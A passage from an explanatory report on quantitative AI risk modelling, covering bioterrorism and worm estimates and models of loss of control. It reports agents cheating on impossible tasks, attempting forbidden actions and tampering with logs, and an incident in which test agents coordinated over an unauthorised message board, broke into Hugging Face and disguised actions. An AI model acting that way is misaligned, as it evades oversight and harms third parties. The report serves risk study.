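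Under the rounded inputs, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the baseline risk, but with AI, science and engineering graduates account for 63% because there are so many of them. The trial would measure only the rise from 1% to 11% in the share of graduates who can make a virus. Changing that input alone raises the yearly risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. The rest of the rise to 1.4% comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and make more people willing to try. A trial that exactly met the threshold would therefore establish only about a third of the increase.

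The attack plans, by contrast, have no separate effect on the result. People who can make a virus today are unusually capable, so they should also be good at overcoming practical obstacles. Those who needed AI's help in the laboratory would probably be less capable, but Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up the difference, so the third row stays the same.

### Reviewers who agreed on average

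Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined medians were a yearly epidemic risk of 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI, with expected deaths of 2,000 and 8,000 respectively. These are close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which may have influenced them.

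The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. For some inputs, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. The six experts' median for the epidemic risk tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, even though nothing in the scenario makes epidemics less deadly. Medians of separate answers can be inconsistent with each other, and with six people, one or two can change a median a lot.

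The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a larger survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covers more kinds of attacker than Righetti's model but requires more deaths, so the two baselines are not directly comparable.

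| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed models with protection against jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and laws requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought these would remove almost 90% of the increase. If that is right, an estimate of what AI could do without safeguards is a poor measure of the risk from an AI that has them.

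The written test has a higher figure than the third row, which is odd because enabling half of non-experts to make a virus is much stronger evidence of danger. The experts may have treated a high test score as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. A conditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster would infer from the condition, so the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% does not isolate the harm that one capability would cause.

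Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the respondents' answers imply that the median expert's estimate should then have risen fivefold. But an expert might conclude that the test was easier than it looked, and raise the estimate by less.

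### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) model worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms used powerful attack code developed by the US National Security Agency and appeared within two months of the code leaking, which suggests that writing such code was the main obstacle to making them.

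Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for code that can take control of any of more than 10 million systems without the user clicking on anything. In their hypothetical scenario, a study finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop one when each works alone for three months. They also assume that anyone can download the AI model and that it has no safeguards.

The risk model divides attackers into five classes. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are capable of launching a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to launch one in a given year. If the results are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅). Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti model only the first worm because it might prompt better defences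 or copycat attacks.

They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey experts and superforecasters, who received background material without the authors' estimates. There were 21 respondents in mid-2025 and 17 in a second wave that ended in January 2026. The median estimates of willingness, from the second wave, differed sharply:

| Class of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
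|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Groups of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Only four experts answered in that wave, so the figures in their column are not robust. The first two rows are well supported, because individual hackers released many worms before better security made this harder around 2005. Halstead and Righetti argue that a worm attracts too much attention to suit criminal gangs. The gang behind the 2008 Conficker worm infected so many machines that it never dared to use them for a major attack. The superforecasters' 90% implies that at least one gang would almost certainly take the risk.

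Suppose that, with AI's help, individual professionals had a 25% chance of being capable and gangs had a 50% chance. If we use 85% for the professionals' willingness and ignore the other classes, the chance of an attack is 23% with the authors' 4% for gangs' willingness and 57% with the superforecasters' 90%. The total differs by a factor of only 2.5, although the estimates of gangs' willingness differ by a factor of more than 20, because the professionals already contribute a substantial risk.

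The example also shows a weakness in the model, which treats everyone in a class as equally capable. If ten hackers were willing and each independently had a 25% chance of being capable, the chance that at least one could attack would be 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Halstead and Righetti write that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better.

With the authors', experts' and superforecasters' inputs, the model suggests that AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Respondents to the first wave also estimated the risk for 2026 directly:

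| Median direct estimate | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

The increases are similar, but the estimated baseline damage is about ten times the level implied by the record since 2009, and Halstead and Righetti consider that estimate implausible. The answer format probably raised it. Respondents divided their probability among ranges of damage, and the median expert gave a 0.095% chance to losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. That range alone adds about $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage, at least as much as the historical average for all worms.

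The risk model also leaves out any benefit to defenders, who can use AI to find and repair the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit most in the first three months after an AI model's release, before users have installed the repairs. Defenders might start to gain after six to twelve months, as software that developers have checked with AI replaces older versions.

The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the capability in 2029, and the median expert expected it in 2031. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti do not think their threshold has been met, because nobody has released such a model without strong safeguards. But they cannot rule out that a freely available version would meet it,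 and they now consider both forecasts conservative.

### How far to trust the estimates

Events have begun to test only the dates in these surveys, and in both cases AI advanced faster than the respondents expected. Their estimates of harm could still be sound, because predicting AI progress requires different knowledge from predicting what criminals will do with it.

The estimated increases are similar: sevenfold in Righetti's model, sixfold among the reviewers, fivefold in the larger biology survey and three- to fivefold for worms. But they are not independent. Righetti used the biology survey to help set the model's inputs and co-wrote the study of worms. The five superforecasters who reviewed the model had also taken part in the biology survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended them because they had given high-quality answers. The respondents may also all tend to multiply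 a small probability by a few when someone describes an alarming development.

The models are more useful for identifying what people disagree about. A laboratory trial could settle much of the argument over how many graduates can make a virus, but it couldn't show how many would want to. Brown and Cox's objection that attackers respond to what they learn applies to any fixed estimate of willingness. Righetti suggests that governments may be able to narrow the range of estimates with intelligence that researchers cannot see.

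An estimate to the nearest order of magnitude is enough for some decisions. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year at about $100 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and prevented most of those deaths would be worth buying even at the bottom of the range. Righetti also concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which the report puts at $100 billion. But the central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, so the model cannot show whether the true figure is above or below it.

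## Models of misalignment and loss of control

In a model of loss of control, the AI system may itself be the threat, whereas models of bioterrorism and computer worms start with the people who might attack. The main worry is misalignment, in which an AI system has aims that its developers did not intend. Such a system might resist correction because correction would interfere with those aims.

The top event, loss of control, is harder to define than an epidemic. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. An agent that uploads a file without permission and an AI that wipes out humanity could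 both count as loss of control, so two estimates of its probability can differ a thousandfold without contradicting each other.

### A fault tree without numbers

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It concentrates on an AI that reaches this level by repeatedly improving itself. It also includes an influence diagram, which shows how people's decisions could change the events in the tree. For example, people could confine the AI, build a culture of safety among AI researchers, or enable some AIs to stop others from taking control.

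The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Barrett and Baum worked, explains that if future research supplied probabilities for the parts of the model, analysts could estimate how much each measure would help. Barrett, Baum and Roman Yampolskiy made a first attempt at this later that year. According to the institute, disagreement between experts strongly affected the estimated risk. It also affected the advice, because how strongly the AI should be confined depended on some of the disputed inputs.

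### Six probabilities for power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put numbers on a chain of six claims about the world by 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. Each probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true:

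| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
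| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third claim especially hard to judge. He thought a system that would not seek power under any circumstances would be very difficult to build, but one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets might not be. He gave the fourth claim 65%, weighing developers' carelessness against the strong incentives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

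The total is very sensitive to these judgements. Low and high values for the six claims produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the six claims. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has shown the first two claims to be true can set both to 100%, which raises the product to 9.9%.

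### The objection to long chains

Breaking a scenario into many steps can lower its estimated probability for reasons unrelated to the risk. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses three versions of the problem.

People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give a six-step story at most 53%, and a twelve-step version of the same story at most 28%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so the estimate for that step should assume a world that has handled AI badly. If Carlsmith's 40% for that step should have been 60%, the total would be 7.7%. A catastrophe could also skip a step, for example if a researcher built a dangerous system out of curiosity.

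Carlsmith replies that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent. To allow for catastrophes that skip a step, Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two.

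The objection is a good reason to think the 5% may be too low, but it doesn't show by how much. Other biases could push the estimate up. Carlsmith notes that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that the friends and colleagues who discuss this one mostly already worry about it. Giving the three-step and six-step versions to separate groups of forecasters would show how much the number of steps matters.

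### A Bayesian network

An entrant in an essay competition on AI risk used several of Carlsmith's figures in a Bayesian network with eleven variables. In the network, a catastrophe requires someone to build the AI, and the AI must have the means (enough power), the motive (misaligned goals) and the opportunity (a way around human control). The network gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

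The entrant argued that a simple chain of probabilities can make people overconfident, but the network's low result for 2070 is due largely to its inputs. Carlsmith gives a 65% chance that building such an AI will be both possible and affordable. The network uses 65% for a workable design and another 65% for affordable hardware, and treats them as independent, so the chance of having both is only 42%. Using a single 65% for both would raise the result to about 2.5%. The network also assumes only a 20% chance that the AI is connected to systems through which it could cause a catastrophe, and doubling that figure would double the result.

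The network is more useful for showing a dependence that is only implicit in Carlsmith's chain. If developers can see that an AI is misaligned, powerful and able to evade control, the network gives a 1% chance that they will have enough incentive to build and use it. If they cannot see this, the chance is 80%. With the other central values unchanged, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 is about 0.2% if developers can always see the danger and 2.9% if they never can.

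### A bow-tie with a very precise answer

A preprint from June 2026 puts numbers on a bow-tie diagram, with loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070 as the critical event. It has six threats, each with two or three safeguards that fail between 30% and 80% of the time. The most likely values give these results:

| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all its safeguards fail | Contribution |
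|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers about its aims | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI gets round its off switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People turn an obedient AI into a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4%. The modellers then gave each input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which produced a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

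This interval is far too narrow. The simulation draws every input independently, but many inputs rest on the same few sources and arguments, so they are probably too high or too low together. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, the chance of losing control is 8.2% with all six threat probabilities at the bottom of their ranges and 17.9% with all six at the top. If the safeguards' failure rates also rose and fell with the threat probabilities, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 23%.

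Even that interval is valid only if the safeguards on each path fail independently. An AI that can deceive its developers might defeat both its safety training and the monitoring. If the safeguards on each path always failed together, the total would be about 38%. The model also treats the threats as separate, although an AI that seeks power may well also deceive people and bypass its off switch. If the smaller threats led to loss of control only when the largest one did, the original 12.4% would fall to 2.7%.

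The inputs have little data behind them. The failure rate for containing an AI draws on informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another to release it. The modellers cite Carlsmith's 40% for the failure rate of alignment techniques, but that figure is his probability that safe systems are much harder to build. They present their result as consistent with expert estimates, but many of their inputs came from those same estimates.

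The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that safeguards would limit the damage. But the formula for this score already multiplies by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, above the top of the scale because the formula adds up six consequences.

### Completion, safe stop or escape

Small losses of control have already happened, so researchers can study them directly. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models an agent that repeatedly attempts a task. An attempt can end the run in one of three ways: the agent completes the task, stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a human for help), or escapes (by taking an action with an effect outside its permitted limits). Otherwise the agent tries again until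 it reaches its limit on attempts. Statisticians call the chance of each ending at a given attempt a hazard, and these hazards compete because a run can end in only one way.

If the chances of completion, a safe stop and an escape stay constant at *s*, *g* and *e* per attempt, and *h* is their sum, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is (*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ). In this invented example, an agent can make up to 50 attempts:

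| Task | Completion per attempt | Safe stop per attempt | Escape per attempt | Escape within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 10% | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Impossible, and the agent never stops | 0% | 0% | 1% | 39% |
| Impossible, but the agent often stops | 0% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

The agent has the same chance of escaping on each attempt in all three rows, but it makes many more attempts when it has no way to finish or stop. Bouke cites a test in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of impossible coding tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a human.

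Bouke also splits the chance of an escape into the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and the chance that its environment lets the action succeed. In one study, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the environment stopped them in half of the runs in which they tried. Training mainly affects whether the agent tries, and tighter permissions mainly affect whether it succeeds.

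Bouke estimates the probability of escape by applying the Aalen–Johansen estimator to logs. This estimator allows for runs that reach their limit before they end in any of the three ways. Suppose that 2 of 100 runs escape on the first attempt and 38 end in other ways, leaving 60. Twenty of these have a limit of one attempt, and 4 of the other 40 escape on the second. The estimated probability of escape within two attempts is 2% + (60% × 4/40) = 8%. Counting six escapes in 100 runs would give 6%, because this treats the 20 runs that reached their limit as safe. The method works only if the limits are fixed in advance and do not depend on how a run is going.

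Bouke checked 102 evaluations of AI agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found that none had all the data the full model needs. Only 20 fully recorded both safe stops and rule-breaking as separate outcomes, and 79 did not distinguish runs that reached their limit from other failures. Only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones. In 90, it was unclear whether the agent knew its limit, which matters because an agent that knows it is on its last attempt may behave differently.

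The 22 incident reports that Bouke examined have other gaps. In 13 of them, the agent carried on instead of stopping, and nine do not make clear whether it could have completed its task within its limits. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command did not work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A simple count of outcomes would have missed this. The reports also leave out how many attempts at forbidden actions the environment blocked, so nobody can use them to estimate how often agents attempt such actions.

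The agents that broke into Hugging Face had set up a message board, and according to OpenAI's figures, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was (0.93/198) / (0.07/700) = 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This supports the idea that impossible tasks are especially risky, but the ratio only compares tasks and does not give the chance of an escape per attempt.

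### Unsafe instructions without probabilities

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose not to estimate probabilities in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They include Jakub Kryś, who had helped build SaferAI's cybercrime models, and they argue that SaferAI's method fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. Security researchers have a standard way to divide a cyberattack into steps, but there is no equivalent for loss of control. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, and tests of propensity (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) are too immature to supply the inputs.

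The Reactor Safety Study also had no past catastrophes to draw on, but Rasmussen's team could still estimate risk from failure records for pumps and valves. The nearest equivalent for AI is propensity tests, so their immaturity is the strongest of the three reasons.

Carlucci and colleagues instead applied Leveson's method, STPA, to an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who controls what, and looks for ways each instruction could be unsafe. For example, a safety team might shut the agent down only after it has done damage. This can happen without any part failing, because the warning may wait in a queue or the company's rules may require a slow approval.

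They also looked for ways ordinary work could weaken safeguards. If reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, they may only check that the two match. If the company upgrades the agent overnight, its monitoring may still be set up for the old version. They also found that a composite of AI companies' published policies included a role with authority to expand an AI's use but none with authority to reduce it.

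Carlucci and colleagues did not rank these problems, because they thought numbers based on public information alone would give a false impression of precision. Their work is therefore of little help to a manager who can fix only one problem. However, some of the findings involve things a company can measure, such as a 30-minute delay in monitoring. If half of all harmful runs in a company's logs finished within 30 minutes, shutting the agent down after a warning could stop at most the other half.

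STPA is also difficult to apply to misalignment. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used it to write prompts that help analysts find AI-related causes of lost control. They did not try to cover alignment, and they say it is an open question whether the approach would work for superintelligent AI. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that an AI can act on the people and institutions meant to control it. It might tamper with the logs its developer relies on, or influence the politicians who oversee the developer. Each success could make the next one easier, so analysts cannot assume the safeguards will stay the same while control is being lost.

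### What evidence could supply the inputs

Companies can already measure some of the inputs. Stix and colleagues recommend focusing on where an AI system is used, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do, because researchers do not yet understand which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control. For example, a company can count its agents that can delete backups or approve their own code.

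Propensity tests could estimate how likely an agent is to attempt a forbidden action. Bouke proposes that testers decide beforehand which forbidden actions will succeed, so they can measure the agent's behaviour separately from the weaknesses of its environment. Incident reports could show how often agents attempt forbidden actions in everyday use if companies also reported blocked attempts and the total number of runs.

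These rates would mostly describe minor incidents. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also decline to estimate a probability of extinction. They warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest. A thousand unauthorised uploads would be strong evidence about the next upload, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could keep control of a country's power grid while people tried to take it back.

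An AI system's goals are the hardest input to measure. A pump has no goals, so its past failures are a reasonable guide to future ones under similar conditions. Carlsmith describes misaligned AI systems that behave well long after their release, until better opportunities make openly seeking power worth the risk of getting caught.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has such goals. If the model would never reveal them before it had a real opportunity, a million harmless runs would leave the probability at 5%, because a model without those goals would produce the same record. If it would reveal them in one of every thousand runs on average, 3,000 harmless runs would reduce the probability to about 0.3%. The analyst needs to know how well the model can hide its goals, which harmless runs cannot show. The runs also test only one model, so they provide little evidence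 about the next model's goals.

For now, estimates of catastrophic loss of control depend mainly on expert judgement. If an expert gives only an overall figure, readers who disagree cannot tell whether they differ on how soon dangerous systems will arrive, how likely they are to be misaligned, or whether people could stop them. Carlsmith's 5% estimate also rests on personal judgement, but a reader can change any of its six probabilities and see how the overall estimate changes.

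## Allowing for scenarios the model leaves out

The company's event tree gives 0.001 permanent data losses a year, but that total covers only the losses somebody thought of. The tree left out the lost archive, for example, and even with a branch for the archive, it would omit any scenario nobody has noticed yet. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018), who had worked in the field for more than 60 years, ranked incompleteness above every other criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

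### Known and unknown gaps

NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on handling uncertainty in PRA, divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a model, such as the reviewer's error rate. Model uncertainty arises when experts have not agreed on how to represent something, such as whether to treat the permission check and the reviewer as independent. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Analysts can address parameter uncertainty by giving the parameter a distribution, and model uncertainty by running the model under two rival assumptions. Neither method helps with completeness uncertainty, because a simulation varies only the branches already in the model.

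Analysts know about some of the scenarios their models leave out. A nuclear plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may leave out the effects of ageing because there is no agreed method. The plant can then do a bounding analysis to check whether even the worst credible outcome is too small to affect the decision. It can also limit the decision to what the model covers. If the model leaves out fires, for example, the plant can avoid changing any equipment that protects against fire. Similarly, a company whose risk model leaves out payments could keep its AI agent away from the payment system. Garrick thinks many known gaps remain by choice, because analysts know how to fill them but regulations do not require it.

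Analysts can't bound the risk from a scenario that nobody has thought of, so the NRC relies on other protections for these gaps, such as safety margins, which make a system stronger than the calculations require.

### A row for everything else

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any finite list must be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but denied that it was a reason not to build reactors, since the alternatives have unlisted dangers too. They proposed adding a single "other" row to the table to cover every scenario not already in it. Analysts would use Bayes' theorem to estimate the frequency of these scenarios, given that none of them has happened yet.

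A record without unlisted losses is less reassuring when it is short, as it is for a new AI model. The 3/*n* rule for clean test runs gives a rough upper bound on the rate of these losses. If companies have used an agent for 30,000 company-years without one, the bound is 0.0001 per company per year, a tenth of the event tree's total. After 100 company-years, it is 0.03, or 30 times the total.

The clean record is also partly misleading, because analysts add each surprise to the list after it happens, which leaves the "other" row empty however many surprises there have been. Suppose companies suffered five permanent losses in 1,000 company-years, and two of them were on nobody's list beforehand. A fair estimate for new surprises would be about two in 1,000 company-years, rather than the zero suggested by the empty row. To make this estimate, companies have to keep old versions of their lists,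 and they still have to guess how large the next surprise will be.

Two teams can estimate how many scenarios are missing by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. For example, if one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 20 are on both lists, the first team found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios. If it also found two-thirds of all scenarios, there are about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. If the teams think alike, however, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Giving the teams different search methods helps. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) points out that different methods can produce different lists for the same problem.

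### The chance that the argument is wrong

A missing scenario is only one way for a risk estimate to fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for every kind of error at once. An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe X assumes that the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

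Suppose a model estimates a risk at one in a million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong and the risk is 1%. The total risk is (0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001), or about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the model is wrong, so a safeguard that halved the modelled risk would reduce the total by less than 5%.

The correction matters mainly for very low estimates. With the same chance of error, an estimate of 10% would fall only to 9.99%. The correction nearly always raises a very low estimate, because almost any risk that would apply if the argument failed is higher than the estimate.

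The total depends heavily on two numbers that somebody has to choose. In this table, the modelled risk is always one in a million:

| Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 11 |
| 1% | 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,001 |

Retraction rates give some evidence about the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They treat this as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest estimating separately the probabilities that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly and that the calculations are correct. If those probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of at least one flaw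 is 1.2%.

Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis estimated that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of creating matter that could destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw in the argument was 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the estimated risk. AI risk models have weaker foundations than particle physics, so even a 1% chance of a serious flaw seems optimistic.

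Ord and colleagues concede that the risk if the argument is unsound is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, after the Brookhaven collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the safety case relied partly on the Earth's survival. Survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. When they corrected the argument, they estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

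One way to choose the number is to estimate the risk without the model. Suppose the company knows that similar firms permanently lose data about once a century, and thinks there is a 20% chance that its event tree is badly wrong. The combined estimate is (0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.0028 losses a year, nearly three times the tree's figure. For human extinction, there is no comparable record on which to base the second rate.

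Ord and colleagues instead start from the number of deaths society would accept. If it would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second half of the formula must be less than about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a good argument.

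Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. That reply works only when there is no plausible way for the action to cause harm, and advanced AI could plausibly cause harm in several ways. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a tiny estimate of AI risk, but it does not provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

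### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the agents that caused the trouble had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

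While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to install software, and they turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records, so their detailed classifications are less certain than their overall findings.

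The main published models of AI risk had no branch for AI agents coordinating with one another. In SaferAI's cybercrime models and the GovAI models of worms and bioterrorism, people choose the targets and AI helps them. Carlsmith's claim that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways is broad enough to include cooperating agents, but it covers only cases that do more than $1 trillion of damage. None of the six threats in the bow-tie from June 2026 is coordination between agents. Wisakanto and colleagues came closest. They warned that interactions between AI systems can create risks that are hard to predict from each system alone, but they did not describe this scenario or estimate its probability.

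As with the coding agents in Vaid's experiments, testing each agent alone would have been a poor way to predict what the group would do. Evaluators might have expected a few separate attempts, but not hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries and dividing up the work.

### What might have caught it

A systematic hazard search, such as the one in PRA for AI, had a reasonable chance of finding the route. Assessors would have listed the software service among the agents' connections and asked what it made possible. They would have been less likely to foresee agents making sacrifices for a group. Such searches find unfamiliar combinations of things already in their categories, but only if someone does the search. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their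 AI.

Independent teams can notice each other's omissions, especially if one team is assigned to prove the system dangerous. But if OpenAI had told both teams that the agents were isolated, both might have left out communication. Building several models of the same risk has a similar weakness. Physicists used three arguments to show that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless, and each later argument covered cases in which the earlier ones failed. But a false assumption shared by all three would defeat them all, just as a common cause can defeat several safeguards.

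Near-miss reports were probably the best chance of a specific warning. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 26 June a model gained administrator access to the shared service. Either event could have prompted an analyst to add a branch for communicating agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Logs help only if somebody notices the incident and understands its importance, and they are no help when the first incident of its kind is a disaster. Agents can also interfere with them. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale.

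An explicit allowance for unknown scenarios would have made OpenAI's risk estimate less reassuring. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample allowance of this kind. It covers every cause, including ones nobody could have found, but it would not have directed anyone's attention to the shared service. A large enough allowance can also outweigh the rest of the model, so that two designs with very different known risks look almost equally dangerous.

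Safety margins can work even when the risk estimate is wrong. If the test network had been fully disconnected from the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever their motives. But the separation between agents was also meant to be such a safeguard, and it failed because they all used the same service. A margin protects against unknown causes only if it exists, so companies have to test it. Margins also cost money and make a system less useful, and without an estimate of the risk it is hard to know how many are worthwhile.

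### Open-ended causes and a closed list of outcomes

Some researchers, including Jackson and colleagues, doubt that a list of AI failures could be adequate, because general-purpose AI is too open-ended for analysts to define the full range of what could go wrong. Even a complete list could go out of date if an AI system began to fail in new ways.

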